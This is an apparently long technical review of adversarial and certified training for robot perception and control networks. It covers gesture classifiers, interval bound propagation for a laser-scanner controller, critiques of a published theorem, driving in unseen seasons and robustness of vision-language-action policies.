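Training all the layers raised robust accuracy substantially. A ResNet50 trained at radius 2 had 55.3% robust accuracy on validation images, against an attack with four times its training radius. The 2021 version had 32.5% at radius 2, on images it had trained on. The 2021 results are therefore weak evidence of what adversarial training can achieve on this task.

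### Adversarial weight perturbation

The follow-up also tested adversarial weight perturbation, a method from *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu, Xia and Wang, 2020). The method addresses the common problem of networks becoming much more robust on their training images than on new ones. In one of that paper's CIFAR-10 runs, robust accuracy after 200 epochs was 84% on training images and 43% on test images.

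Wu, Xia and Wang found that this gap tends to be smaller when the adversarial loss changes little as the weights change. They therefore train the network to keep its loss low even after a harmful change to its weights. Let R(θ) be the average worst-case loss over the training balls. Their objective is

min over θ of [ max over v of R(θ + v) ], with ‖v_l‖ ≤ γ‖θ_l‖ for every layer l.

Here v is a change to the weights, and γ, typically 0.005, limits the change in each layer to a fraction of the size of that layer's weights. The limit is relative because, in many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 does not change the output.

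For each batch, training goes through four steps:

1. Find a high-loss input in the ball around each image, as in ordinary adversarial training.
2. Move the weights a small distance in the direction that most increases the average loss on these inputs.
3. Compute the usual training gradient at the shifted weights.
4. Undo the shift and apply that gradient to the original weights.

Suppose one setting of the weights has a loss of 0.2 that jumps to 1.0 when the weights change by half a percent, while another has a loss of 0.3 that rises only to 0.35. Ordinary adversarial training favors the first setting, and weight perturbation favors the second. On CIFAR-10, weight perturbation raised a ResNet-18's best robust accuracy from 52.79% to 55.39% and added about 8% to the training time. Random weight changes had to be far larger to flatten the loss similarly, and they did not improve robustness.

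### From the best network to a constant answer

The follow-up's results on the gesture task varied enormously. The table gives averages over five runs, with AWP standing for adversarial weight perturbation.

| Network | Training radius | Robust accuracy (validation, radius 8) | Clean accuracy (new test images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0 | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| ResNet50 | 2 | 55.3% | 76.0% |
| ResNet50 | 8 | 60.7% | 51.8% |
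| ResNet152 | 8 | 44.5% | 41.7% |
| ViT-Small | 0 | 0.8% | 94.1% |
| ViT-Small | 8 | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| ViT-Large | 0 | 20.8% | 85.9% |
| ViT-Large | 2 | 67.1% | 89.6% |
| ViT-Large | 8 | 58.0% | 47.2% |
| ViT-Large with AWP | 8 | 89.7% | 88.9% |

A ViT-Small with standard training was the most accurate network on clean images, at 94.1%. The most robust was a ViT-Large trained at radius 8 with weight perturbation, at 89.7%. Its clean accuracy was 88.9%, so it misclassified about 51 of the 459 test images, compared with about 27 for the standard ViT-Small. If attacks are not a concern, the standard network is the better choice.

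Lechner and colleagues concluded from all their tasks that the loss of clean accuracy outweighs the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. That does not fit this network, which gained 89 percentage points of robust accuracy over the standard ViT-Small and lost about 5 points of clean accuracy. It was also slightly more accurate on clean images than a standard ViT-Large. However, iterated FGSM is a weaker test than AutoAttack, and the attacked images came from the same collection as the training images. The follow-up also used accuracy on the new images in place of trials on the robot, so it did not measure false mode changes that could be compared with those of 2021.

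Weight perturbation did not reliably fix the problem either. It worked for ViT-Large at radius 8, but it lowered a ResNet50's clean accuracy at the same radius from 51.8% to 41.4%.

Many of the worst results were close to 41.7%. In five combinations of network and training method, the average was 41.7% and the standard deviation over five runs was 0.0. "Idle" is the correct label for 190 of the 459 test images, or 41.4%. The robust accuracy in these five combinations was about 44%, close to the share of "idle" among the original images. The simplest interpretation is that these networks labeled every image "idle", although this doesn't explain the small difference between 41.7% and 41.4% on the test images.

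Such a network misclassifies every "enable" and "disable" gesture. This error is systematic only in a loose sense, because the network classifies idle images correctly. In the 2021 experiment, it would have had a perfect score of zero false mode changes, because the robot doesn't start without an "enable" command.

At the same radius, ViT-Large with weight perturbation was right on about 90% of attacked images, so the balls were not large enough to make a constant answer optimal. A much better solution existed, but training failed to find it. Lechner and colleagues set the weights of the output layer to zero before training, so every network began by giving all images the same answer, which may have contributed to the failure.

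### Too few images for robust training

Robot builders often have at most a few thousand training images. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) showed in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* that adversarial training can make a network less robust when data is this limited. A network fails under attack if it is already wrong on the clean image or if the attack can change its answer. Adversarial training makes answers harder to change, but with little data it can cause so many new errors on clean images that the total number of failures under attack rises.

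They proved this for a linear classifier. In one of their examples, each input has 1,000 coordinates. The first is 6 for one class and −6 for the other, and the remaining 999 are random noise. The attack can move the first coordinate by up to 4, so a classifier that uses only that coordinate is always right. But with just 50 training examples, chance patterns in the noise also separate the two classes. Standard training weights the first coordinate and the noise pattern in a ratio of about 6 to 4.4.

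Training on attacks of size 4 leaves only 2 units of usable signal in each example. The noise pattern doesn't change, so the ratio of signal to noise drops to about 2 to 4.4. The noise pattern is useless on new inputs. By their formula, the error rate under attack rises from about 0.3% after standard training to about 18% after adversarial training.

Clarysse and colleagues found the same effect in real images. They trained a ResNet50 on only 500 CIFAR-10 images, and the attack could black out any 2-by-2-pixel square. Adversarial training raised the error rate under attack from 62% to 68%. The share of images on which the attack could change the answer fell slightly, from 47% to 45%, but the error rate on unaltered images rose from 45% to 53%. In another experiment, they trained a linear classifier on 300 infrared images to tell two hand poses apart. Its error rate under attack rose with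 the size of the black squares used in training.

These attacks cover, blur or darken the object, so they remove information about the class much more directly than small changes to all the pixels do. With enough images, adversarial training helped against them too. In the gesture retest it clearly increased robustness, so that task had enough data to avoid this failure. The same mechanism could still explain part of the lost clean accuracy, since small training sets contain many chance patterns.

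### Why it matters when errors occur

Lechner told TechTalks for its article *Adversarial training reduces safety of neural networks in robots* that where errors occur is what matters in robotics, while the main concern in computer vision is how many there are. The article compares two networks that are each wrong 5% of the time. One makes scattered errors that do little harm, while the other makes several in a row and crashes the robot.

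Simulated driving supports this. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) hid the car ahead from a self-driving system at random moments. They varied how much of the time the system could see the car and how long the gaps lasted. The collision rate fell as the system saw the car more of the time, but stopped improving at about 75%. The length of the gaps had a much larger effect. Even when the system seldom saw the car, it could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough.

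This is partly because tracking software keeps an object for a while after the detector loses sight of it. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after nine missed detections in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. If each detection fails independently 5% of the time, the probability that a given run of 14 will all fail is about 6 in 10¹⁹. But if fog or glare hides the car for 14 frames, the crash happens, even though the average error rate may be the same. *The missing link* (2021), which presents a method for arguing that a car's perception is safe, therefore treats the hazard as a sequence of errors and links it to single-frame error rates.

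In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing an intersection without traffic lights, about half of them with false perceptions such as missing or phantom vehicles. Intermittent false perceptions multiplied the odds of a collision by 2.34, and permanent ones by 3.86. Permanent errors may have affected more of the drive, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of timing. At a 5% probability of false perceptions, collisions were no more likely than without them, but the car's smallest distance to other vehicles was on average 1.57 metres shorter.

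Scattered errors can still be harmful. In another test by Piazzoni and colleagues, the system detected a pedestrian in every frame but often failed to recognise that it was the same person. When this happened about half the time, the system could not estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake. The gesture robot has a similar weakness. If a single "enable" label starts it, one wrong frame has a lasting effect, because later "idle" labels do not switch it off. Lechner told TechTalks that the adversarially trained network "sporadically turned the robot on and off".

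### A majority vote over five frames

A simple protection is to act only on the majority of the last five labels. Suppose that each label is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others. The vote can fail only if at least three of the five are wrong. The probability of exactly three is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² = 0.00113,

and adding the cases of four and five wrong labels gives 0.00116, or about 0.12%. At ten votes per second, that is one wrong vote every 86 seconds on average, compared with one wrong label every two seconds without voting.

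Now suppose that the same 5% of labels are wrong, but the errors come in one run of 50 in every 1,000 labels. The vote becomes wrong at the third label of the run and stays wrong for two frames after the run ends, so it is wrong 50 times in 1,000, as often as the individual labels.

Voting also works well only if the network is reasonably accurate. At the radius-2 network's validation error rate of 28%, at least three of five independent labels are wrong about 14% of the time. Voting also delays a real stop command, which takes effect only at its third frame. *Improving Prediction Confidence in Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a stricter rule, under which the system acts only after k identical predictions in a row. A larger k makes decisions more reliable but slower.

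How well a vote works depends on the size of the error regions. Successive camera images of a person standing still differ mainly by sensor noise, so they lie close together in the space of inputs. A transient error covers such a small region that the next image will almost certainly fall outside it, so the vote removes the error. If the region is wide, the images stay inside it until the person, the robot or the light has changed enough, and the vote fails. The labels just before and after each of the 18 false mode changes would therefore have been much better evidence of whether the errors were transient than the spread over scenarios.

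## A robot's laser controller: removing one dangerous region and failing near its edge

The gesture network only switches the robot on and off, but a mistake by the steering network can drive the robot into the person it is following. Lechner and colleagues specified which situations were dangerous and trained the steering network never to drive forward in any of them, instead of using small balls around training examples.

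### Training on a named region

They called the method safety-domain training. A safety domain is a set of inputs D, of any shape, with a label z that the network must respect throughout it. The label can also be a list of allowed outputs. With n training examples and k domains, the objective is

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, f_θ(xᵢ)) + λ · (1/k) Σⱼ [ max over x in Dⱼ of ℓ(zⱼ, f_θ(x)) ].

The first term is the standard training loss. The second, weighted by λ, is the worst loss in each domain, averaged over the domains.

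Adversarial training is the special case in which the first term is dropped and each training example has one domain, the ball around it, with the example's own label. A ball's label comes from one example, so it is only trustworthy nearby, whereas a safety domain is labeled by a person who knows the right answer for the whole set, so it can cover inputs far from every example.

Training repeats these steps:

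1. Draw a batch of examples and a batch of domains.
2. Compute the gradient of the average loss on the examples.
3. Add λ times the gradient of the average worst loss on the domains.
4. Change the weights accordingly.
5. Compute the worst loss over all the domains and compare it with a threshold δ.

Training should stop only when it has run for a minimum number of epochs and the worst loss is at most δ. As printed, the algorithm stops when either condition holds, so it could return a network that breaks the rule. This is presumably a mistake, since the guarantee depends on the loss condition.

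Step 3 requires the worst loss in a domain, which PGD can underestimate. For the laser network, Lechner and colleagues instead used certified training, which minimises an upper bound on the worst loss. If the bound is low enough, no input in the domain can break the rule.

### Interval bound propagation

They obtained the bound by interval bound propagation (IBP), which replaces each number in the network with a range that is sure to contain it. If the inputs to a layer with weights W and offsets b lie within r of a centre c, the outputs lie within |W|r of Wc + b, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. IBP then applies the usual activation function, max(0, x), to both ends of each range. This takes little more computation than running the network twice.

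Suppose that a controller has two laser readings in metres, x₁ and x₂, and chooses between "forward" and "stay". It must not drive forward when x₁ is at most 0.2, wherever x₂ lies between 0 and 3. It has two neurons,

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁),

and drives forward when s = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5 is positive. IBP works through the domain as follows:

1. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 3.2, and so does h₁.
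2. The difference x₂ − x₁ lies between −0.2 and 3, so h₂ lies between 0 and 3.
3. The largest possible s is therefore 3.2 − 0 − 0.5 = 2.7.

The bound is positive, so IBP cannot rule out a forward command, but the controller is safe because s never exceeds −0.1 in this domain. IBP combined the largest h₁, which needs x₂ = 3, with the smallest h₂, which needs x₂ to be no larger than x₁. These two values cannot occur together, but IBP does not account for the input that the two neurons share. With the loss ln(1 + eˢ), the true worst loss is 0.64 and the IBP bound is 2.77.

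Now take a different pair of neurons,

h₁ = max(0, 0.25 − x₁) and h₂ = max(0, 0.25 − x₂),

with s = 0.5 − 20h₁ − 20h₂. In the same domain h₁ is at least 0.05 and h₂ is at least 0, so s is at most 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. This time the bound is exact, because each reading feeds only one neuron. The controller still drives forward whenever both readings are above 0.25.

Training on the IBP bound heavily penalises the first controller, even though it is safe, and favours the second. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) relied on this effect in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They found that the bound can be very loose for an arbitrary network, but that a suitable loss and training schedule change the network until the bound is tight. But this training also rules out many good networks whose safety IBP cannot prove.

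### The rule for the robot

The robot's laser scanner measures 541 distances around it. A nine-layer network uses them to choose one of seven commands: stay, or move forward or backward while going straight, left or right. Lechner and colleagues trained the network on 2,705 scans and validated it on 570.

The researchers defined 240 domains, one for each position of a close object across the laser rays in front of the robot. In every domain, the network had to choose "stay" or one of the three backward commands. They tried three levels of strictness and tested each network by having the robot follow a person through seven courses.

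| Level | Readings of at most 20 cm | All other readings | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Courses passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | No rule | No rule | 98.8% | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| 1 | Three neighbouring rays | 0 to 3 m | 99.7% | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| 2 | One ray | 0 to 3 m | 97.1% | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| 3 | One ray | 0 to 4 m | 57.3% | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

Nearly every reading in these domains can take any value from 0 to 3 metres, so the domains are far larger than the balls in image classification, where a pixel value can move by only a few percent of its range.

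Lechner and colleagues found a scan for which the standard network chose "forward" with a large object 10 cm in front of the robot. As intended, the rule made the certified networks immune to such attacks. However, the domains contain every combination of the other readings, including many no real room would produce, so finding a dangerous scan does not show how often the robot would meet one. Lechner told TechTalks that the team never saw the standard network crash the robot.

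At levels 1 and 2, a single reading above 3 metres puts a scan outside every domain, so the guarantee doesn't cover it even if a person is standing 10 cm ahead. Unless the software caps the readings, this will happen in many larger rooms. Even when the guarantee applies, the robot could still reverse into something.

### What went wrong on the courses

The level-1 network failed on the course around boxes and in a narrow hallway. The level-2 network failed on both and at a gate. Lechner reports that the certified network was too defensive in the hallway, where the standard network had no trouble.

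Seven courses are a small test. If two failures were spread at random over the 14 runs of the standard and level-1 networks, both would be in the level-1 network's runs 23% of the time. The validation scans are better evidence of a difference between the two networks, because the level-1 network got about 45 more of the 570 scans wrong than the standard network did.

Lechner and colleagues classed the failures as conditional errors for two reasons. The stricter networks also failed on every course where the level-1 network failed, and the failures at levels 1 and 2 happened only while the robot was moving forward, which the researchers took to mean close to the edge of the domains. The first reason is weak. Even if the level-1 and level-2 failures were unrelated, both level-1 failures would be among the three level-2 failures one time in seven. Some courses are also harder, and any less accurate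 network would tend to fail on those first. The second reason is better, because the rule forbids only forward commands and the networks failed during forward motion. But following a person mostly means driving forward, so many failures would happen then whatever their cause.

Many inputs in this space are also close to the edge. Take a scan in which a person is one metre ahead and no reading exceeds 3 metres. Changing one reading from 1 metre to 0.2 metres moves the scan a straight-line distance of 0.8, into a level-2 domain. Changing all 541 readings by 10 cm would move it 0.1 × √541, or about 2.3. An ordinary scan from a small room is thus nearer to a forbidden domain than to many scans of almost the same scene. A network that changes its answer gradually will be too cautious across much of that room.

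The level-3 result looks like a different failure. According to the follow-up study, the scans were evenly spread over the seven commands. Four of the seven are not forward commands, so a network that never drove forward but was otherwise perfect would score 4/7, or 57.1%. The level-3 network scored 57.3% on its training scans. The simplest explanation is that it almost never drove forward, which would also explain why it failed every course. It would then err in all situations that call for forward motion, not only those near the edge of a domain.

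Levels 2 and 3 differ only in the limit on the other readings, yet validation accuracy fell by 20 points between them. One possible reason is that a level-2 network can safely learn to drive forward whenever some reading exceeds 3 metres, because no domain contains such a scan. At level 3, the reading would have to exceed 4 metres. Comparing the level-2 network's commands on scans with and without readings above 3 metres would test this.

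### Wider networks

In the follow-up, Lechner and colleagues repeated the training with networks of up to 5.7 million weights, compared with 360,000 in the original. They trained each network five times but did not run any of them on the robot. They set 80% validation accuracy as the minimum for acceptable driving, based on the 2021 courses. That threshold is rough, since it rests on one network at 84.7% that passed every course and one at 76.8% that failed two.

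| Level | Original width, 360,000 weights | Widest, 5.7 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.2% | 85.2% |
| 2 | 76.3% | 78.5% |
| 3 | 51.8% | 53.9% |

At level 1, the widest network averaged 78.7%, the best average of any certified network but still below the 80% threshold. Extra width added about two points. At least one of the five runs behind that average must have exceeded 80%, because their standard deviation was 3.4 points, too large for all five to be at or below 80%. A developer who trained several networks and kept the best could have had a certified controller just over the threshold.

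The other two changes made the results worse. A smooth activation function left every certified network between 52% and 54%, the same range as level 3, so these networks probably stopped driving forward too. Stronger weight decay, which keeps the weights small, lowered the average at level 1 and made some results vary by 12 points between runs.

Part of the loss may come from longer training rather than from the domains. The certified networks in the follow-up trained for 2,000 epochs and the standard ones for only 20. In 2021, the level-1 network was more accurate than the standard network on the training scans but less accurate on new ones, which is the usual sign of overfitting. A standard network trained for 2,000 epochs would show how much of the gap comes from the longer training, but neither study reports one.

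### Did the rule have to cost accuracy?

The second two-neuron controller shows that it did not. It extends to the real robot with one neuron for each front ray, which becomes active when that ray's reading drops below 25 cm. These neurons can be added to the standard network so that any active one lowers all three forward scores. If the reduction exceeds any lead a forward command can have within a domain, the combined network satisfies all three levels. IBP can prove this because any further neurons that become active can only lower the forward scores more. When every front reading is above 25 cm, the combined network gives the same commands as the standard one.

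A line of ordinary code would do the same job by blocking forward commands whenever a reading in front is 20 cm or less, even if other readings exceed 3 metres. With this safeguard, the standard network would have passed all seven courses, unless one required the robot to drive forward with something that close.

So accurate certified controllers existed, but training did not find them. The same happened with the gesture camera, where some networks gave a constant answer even though they could have done far better. *Learning verifiable representations* (Lechner, 2022), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, again concludes that the side-effects of adversarial training outweigh its benefits for robots in practice. The thesis also presents a method closer to the safeguard. This method adjusts a different type of network, which outputs probabilities over decisions, so that only safe decisions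 remain possible.

A safeguard like this needs a condition that a programmer can write down, such as "a reading of at most 20 cm" in a laser scan. Nobody can write a comparable condition on pixel values for "a person is giving the stop signal", so training on examples, or on balls around them, remains the main option for cameras.

### Certified training by 2026

Lechner and colleagues used plain IBP in both studies. Most newer methods mix it with adversarial training. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises

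α · (IBP upper bound) + (1 − α) · (loss on the attack found by PGD).

The IBP bound overestimates the true worst loss and the PGD loss underestimates it, so the mixture can come closer than either. Another method, SABR, applies IBP only to a smaller box around the input that PGD finds. Neither the mixture nor SABR's loss is a guaranteed bound, so a separate program must check the finished network. The program splits each case into smaller ones, according to which neurons are active, until it has proved the network correct throughout the ball, found an error or run out of time.

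Training with tighter bounds has, surprisingly, generally produced worse networks. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) explain this in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* by citing Jovanović and colleagues, who found that tighter bounds make the training loss less continuous and so harder to minimise.

The latest gains come from distillation, in which a network learns from the outputs or internal features of a teacher network. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) uses adversarially trained teachers and trains the new network's internal features to resemble theirs. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, instead trains the new network's output on an attacked image to match the teacher's output on the clean image, and adds the IBP loss.

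The table compares results on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the checking program proved that the network is right throughout the ball.

| Method | Clean, radius 2 | Certified, radius 2 | Clean, radius 8 | Certified, radius 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, as published in 2021 | 66.8% | 52.9% | 48.9% | 35.0% |
| IBP, retuned in 2026 | 71.4% | 55.5% | 52.6% | 35.1% |
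| MTL-IBP, retuned in 2026 | 79.9% | 64.5% | 54.2% | 35.3% |
| De Palma's distillation | 81.6% | 64.6% | 55.1% | 35.5% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| AD-CERT's adversarially trained teachers | 88.7% | about 0% | 73.6% | about 0% |

At radius 2, the teacher withstood AutoAttack on 72.4% of images, but the checking program could not prove any of the first ten error-free within 1,000 seconds each. For most images, nobody knows whether an error remains, so the teachers' zeros do not mean that the teachers are wrong somewhere in every ball. The main practical difference between the two kinds of training is that certified training gives up accuracy for answers that a program can check.

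Since 2021, certified accuracy has risen by about 12 points at radius 2 but, for networks of the usual type, by less than one point at radius 8. SortNet, a network designed so that its output can never change by more than its input does, reaches 40.4% at radius 8.

The retuned figures come from *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026), which used an automatic search to find the best settings for each method. It found that older methods had performed worse than they could because their settings were poor, and that progress at larger radii had stalled. *CTBENCH* (2024), an earlier comparison under equal conditions, also reported that the advantage of newer methods shrinks considerably when the old ones are well tuned. Even the best figures are somewhat optimistic, because researchers commonly choose their settings on the test images.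 When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on separate images, the results got worse.

*CTBENCH* also reports that certified networks share many of their mistakes, which suggests that these mistakes come from the images or the training method rather than from chance in a single training run.

The radius-8 column is probably more relevant to the laser controller, whose domains are far larger than any of these balls. A better training schedule might still help. Gowal and colleagues' original method enlarges the balls gradually over hundreds of epochs, and Kaulen and colleagues found that a slow transition from the ordinary loss to the certified one was crucial for the best results. The published algorithm for the robot uses the full domains from the first step.

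### The 2021 theorem

Lechner and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason to expect the failures. Their theorem states that, after safety-domain training, the expected loss is no higher on inputs inside the domains than on inputs outside them.

Let A be the expected loss inside, B the expected loss outside, and T the average loss on the training examples. The proof has two halves:

1. Training stops when the worst loss in every domain is at most δ, so A ≤ δ.
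2. Expected loss on new data is at least as high as on training data, and training loss is at least δ, so B ≥ T ≥ δ.

Together these give A ≤ B. The first half assumes that the correct label of every input in a domain is the domain's own label. This assumption fails for the laser controller, whose domains allow four different commands. A network that always chose "stay" in a domain would obey the rule perfectly and still be wrong on every scan there for which the correct command was to reverse.

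The second half has two gaps. First, the assumption about new data concerns the whole distribution, but the proof applies it only to inputs outside the domains. This gap can be closed. If a share p of inputs lies inside the domains, the assumption gives pA + (1 − p)B ≥ T, so B must be at least T when A is no higher than T.

The other gap is more serious. The theorem assumes that δ is at most the total training loss, which includes the domain term, but the proof works only if δ is at most T alone. Suppose half of all inputs lie inside the domains, and the loss is 0.3 everywhere inside them and 0.1 outside. Then T is 0.2, and with λ = 1 the total loss is 0.5. A threshold of δ = 0.4 meets the stated assumptions, yet the loss is three times as high inside as outside, the opposite of the theorem's conclusion.

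Assuming δ ≤ T directly would repair the proof. But that means assuming that the worst loss anywhere in the domains is no higher than the average loss on the training examples, which is already most of the conclusion.

With adversarial training, this stronger assumption is almost impossible to meet. Every training example lies in its own ball, so its loss is at most δ. If the average of these losses is also at least δ, every one of them must equal δ, and no point in any ball can have a higher loss. Real networks do not behave like this, so the theorem is not useful for small balls. The proposition that the other two kinds of error are special cases of conditional errors does not help, because it only relates the definitions.

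Even a correct version of the theorem would only compare two groups of inputs for the same network. It would not show that the training had raised the loss outside the domains, since a standard network might have the same pattern.

### Why errors might gather at the edge

With two more assumptions, Lechner and colleagues also derived the claim that the added errors tend to occur near the edges of the domains. The first assumption, locality, is that the loss at one input does not depend on the loss at inputs more than a distance K away. The second is that retraining a network in the same way does not change its expected loss at any input.

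As printed, the result places the errors at least K away from the domains, the reverse of the claim in the text. The inequality in the proof is also reversed. With both corrected, the argument is that, by locality, training on the domains does not affect an input more than K from every domain, so its expected loss is the same as after standard training. Any input whose expected loss has increased must therefore be within K of a domain.

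This argument is sound, but it does not determine K. If K is large, "near the edge" can include every scan the robot will ever see. Locality is also doubtful for this network because it is convolutional and applies the same weights to every part of the scan, so a change that makes it more cautious about one group of rays also affects the others. The level-3 network seems to have stopped driving forward altogether, which suggests a very large K.

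Lechner, who called the theory limited, gave TechTalks a more modest reading of it, in which adversarial training is in effect "re-weighting the importance of different parts of the data domain". The training objective shows this re-weighting directly, without the theorem. Each of the 2,705 training scans has a weight of 1/2,705, and each of the 240 domains has a weight of λ/240. With λ = 1, one domain counts as much as about 11 scans, and all the domains together count as much as the whole training set. When the network cannot fit both the scans and the domains, or training cannot find parameters that do, the network loses some accuracy on ordinary scans in exchange for a lower worst-case loss on scans that the robot may never encounter.

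## New seasons and rare groups: errors far from every training example

A safety domain can include inputs far from every training example, but nobody can describe every road in autumn, or every bird in front of an unusual background, precisely enough to define a domain that contains them. Small balls around the training examples do not contain these inputs, so any effect adversarial training has on them is a side effect.

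### Driving in unseen seasons

The follow-up study by Lechner and colleagues tested 456 networks in all. It retested the gesture and laser networks and added a driving task, in which a network takes a camera image of 160 by 48 pixels and predicts how sharply the road ahead curves. The training images came from a person driving around a test track in summer and winter. Each trained network then steered a car in VISTA, a simulator based on recorded driving data. A run counted as a crash if the car left the road.

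Lechner and colleagues compared a small convolutional network (440,000 weights) with a larger one (7.7 million) and a vision transformer (2 million). They also tried the small network with a smoother activation function, stronger weight decay and adversarial weight perturbation. They trained every version at each radius from 0 to 8 steps and tested each network in 400 runs. Half of the runs used new summer and winter recordings, and the other half took place in autumn and at night, which the training data did not include.

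In summer and winter, most networks with standard training completed all 200 runs without crashing. At the larger radii, no network drove safely. The large convolutional network and the transformer performed better than the small network. Stronger weight decay helped only at small radii, and the smoother activation function made driving worse.

In autumn and at night, adversarial training made every type of network crash more often, especially in autumn. None of the adversarially trained networks handled the new conditions well, including the two types that had held up best in summer and winter. Across all four conditions combined, standard training produced the best driving.

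Standard training had an advantage on familiar roads, because adversarial training cannot improve a network that never crashes. A network with no crashes in 200 runs could still have a true crash rate of up to about 1.5%. The study reports no repeated training runs for this task, so small differences between the types of network may be due to chance. The main result is more secure, because it held for every type.

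The balls could not help because images from different seasons are too far apart. If a leaf changes from green to orange, its red value might rise from 60 to 200, a change of 140 steps, while the largest ball allowed 8. A ball of radius 140 could also contain pictures of roads that curve the other way, because grey asphalt and green grass differ by less than that, and training would teach the network to give them all the same steering angle. Night images differ less from day images in brightness than they otherwise would, because the researchers rescaled every image to the same average brightness and contrast. They still have a different pattern of light, such as a bright patch in front of the car and darkness beyond it.

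This explains why adversarial training did not help, but not why it did harm. Part of the harm probably came from poor fitting, since the networks trained at large radii already crashed in summer. Adversarial training may also have changed which parts of the image the networks relied on, but the driving test does not measure that.

### Robot policies in 2025 and 2026

Later work on robots has mostly used vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output the movements of a robot arm. In several of these studies, adversarial training reduced performance under normal conditions only slightly or not at all. In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one such model, π₀, on worst-case image noise of up to 8 steps, worst-case errors in the arm's movements, and a range of other disturbances. The table shows how often the model completed simulated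 tasks.

| Test condition | Original π₀ | After robust training |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Dead pixels | 20.8% | 93.8% |
| Rotated image | 73.3% | 94.4% |
| Changed lighting | 94.3% | 95.6% |
| External force on the arm | 37.1% | 40.8% |
| Average over 17 disturbances | 62.6% | 76.6% |

The training did not include the external force, and the gain under that force was less than four points. Training on one kind of disturbance could also make the model handle another worse. A version trained only on errors in the arm's movements succeeded on 64.1% of tasks with rotated images, nine points below the original model. The small ball of image noise was one of many parts of the training, and the main comparisons do not isolate its effect.

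Other studies found that robust training need not harm normal performance. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) reports that success without an attack rose from 95.8% to 96.7% after adversarial training, and the worst result over 21 attack settings rose from 2.5% to 59.2%. *Keep on Going* (2025) describes training walking robots by attacking them only in states where they were vulnerable, because attacks in stable states made them overcautious. Both studies tested disturbances of the kind used in training.

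Such protection can be narrow. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) attacked robot policies with a patch, a pattern placed in the camera's view. One policy failed every time under two different attacks. After training against the first, it succeeded 60.4% of the time under that attack but only 2.8% under the second. The protection apparently transferred better to new tasks than to new attacks. When the researchers added the weight changes from adversarial training on one set of tasks to a policy for another set, its success rate under the patch attack rose from 22.2% to 87.2%. It was still 72.6% when they designed a new patch against the modified policy.

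Larger perturbations can cover bigger changes in conditions, but they can also create a new systematic error. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, found a spotlight setting that cut a model's success on one set of simulated tasks from 81.2% to zero. They then trained the model on images with random changes of brightness, contrast and colour, including hue shifts of up to 180 degrees, and it succeeded 78.8% of the time under the spotlight. It did equally well on black-and-white and colour images, which suggests that it had stopped using colour.

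Under normal light, training on random colours made a model worse at controlling a real robot arm that had to pick up either a red or a blue ball, as instructed. The model without this training succeeded in 63 of 80 trials and picked the wrong ball twice. The model with it succeeded in 39 and picked the wrong ball 37 times. A large hue shift can turn a red ball blue while the instruction remains "red", so the model learned to ignore the one feature that distinguished the balls. When Watanabe and colleagues kept the hue fixed and varied only the other colour properties, the model succeeded in 76 trials under normal light and 71 under the spotlight.

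These changes were random samples from a wide range, not worst-case points in a small ball. But training on them went wrong in the same way as training on large balls, because it kept the original label where it no longer applied. A second model, π₀.₅, often confused the colours even without this training, and the random colours made much less difference to it.

### How a spurious correlation becomes a systematic error

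A feature is spurious if it correlates with the correct label in the training data but does not determine it. Waterbirds, a standard test of this problem, consists of birds pasted onto photographs of landscapes. In 95% of the training images, water birds appear over water and land birds over land. A classifier can therefore do well by using the background, but it will tend to fail on the other 5%, such as ducks in a forest.

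Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, analysed a model with two normally distributed features. The core feature always agrees with the label, while the spurious feature agrees with it in the majority group and disagrees in the minority group. Each feature's separability, m, is the square of the number of standard deviations between its mean and zero. If m₁ = 1 for the core feature and m₂ = 4 for the spurious one, their means are 1 and 2 standard deviations from zero, so the spurious feature is easier to read.

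Let τ be the weight that a linear classifier puts on the spurious feature relative to the core feature. Its accuracy is

Φ( (m₁ ± τm₂) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂) ),

with a plus sign for the majority and a minus sign for the minority. Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. For τ = 0.5, the square root is √2. The majority gets Φ(3/√2) = Φ(2.12), or 98%, and the minority gets Φ(−1/√2) = Φ(−0.71), or 24%.

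The next table gives the results for other weights. The last two columns show overall accuracy when the majority makes up 96% of the data and when the groups are equally large.

| Weight τ | Majority | Minority | Overall, 96% majority | Overall, equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.25 | 96% | 50% | 94% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 24% | 95% | 61% |
| 1 | 99% | 9% | 95% | 54% |

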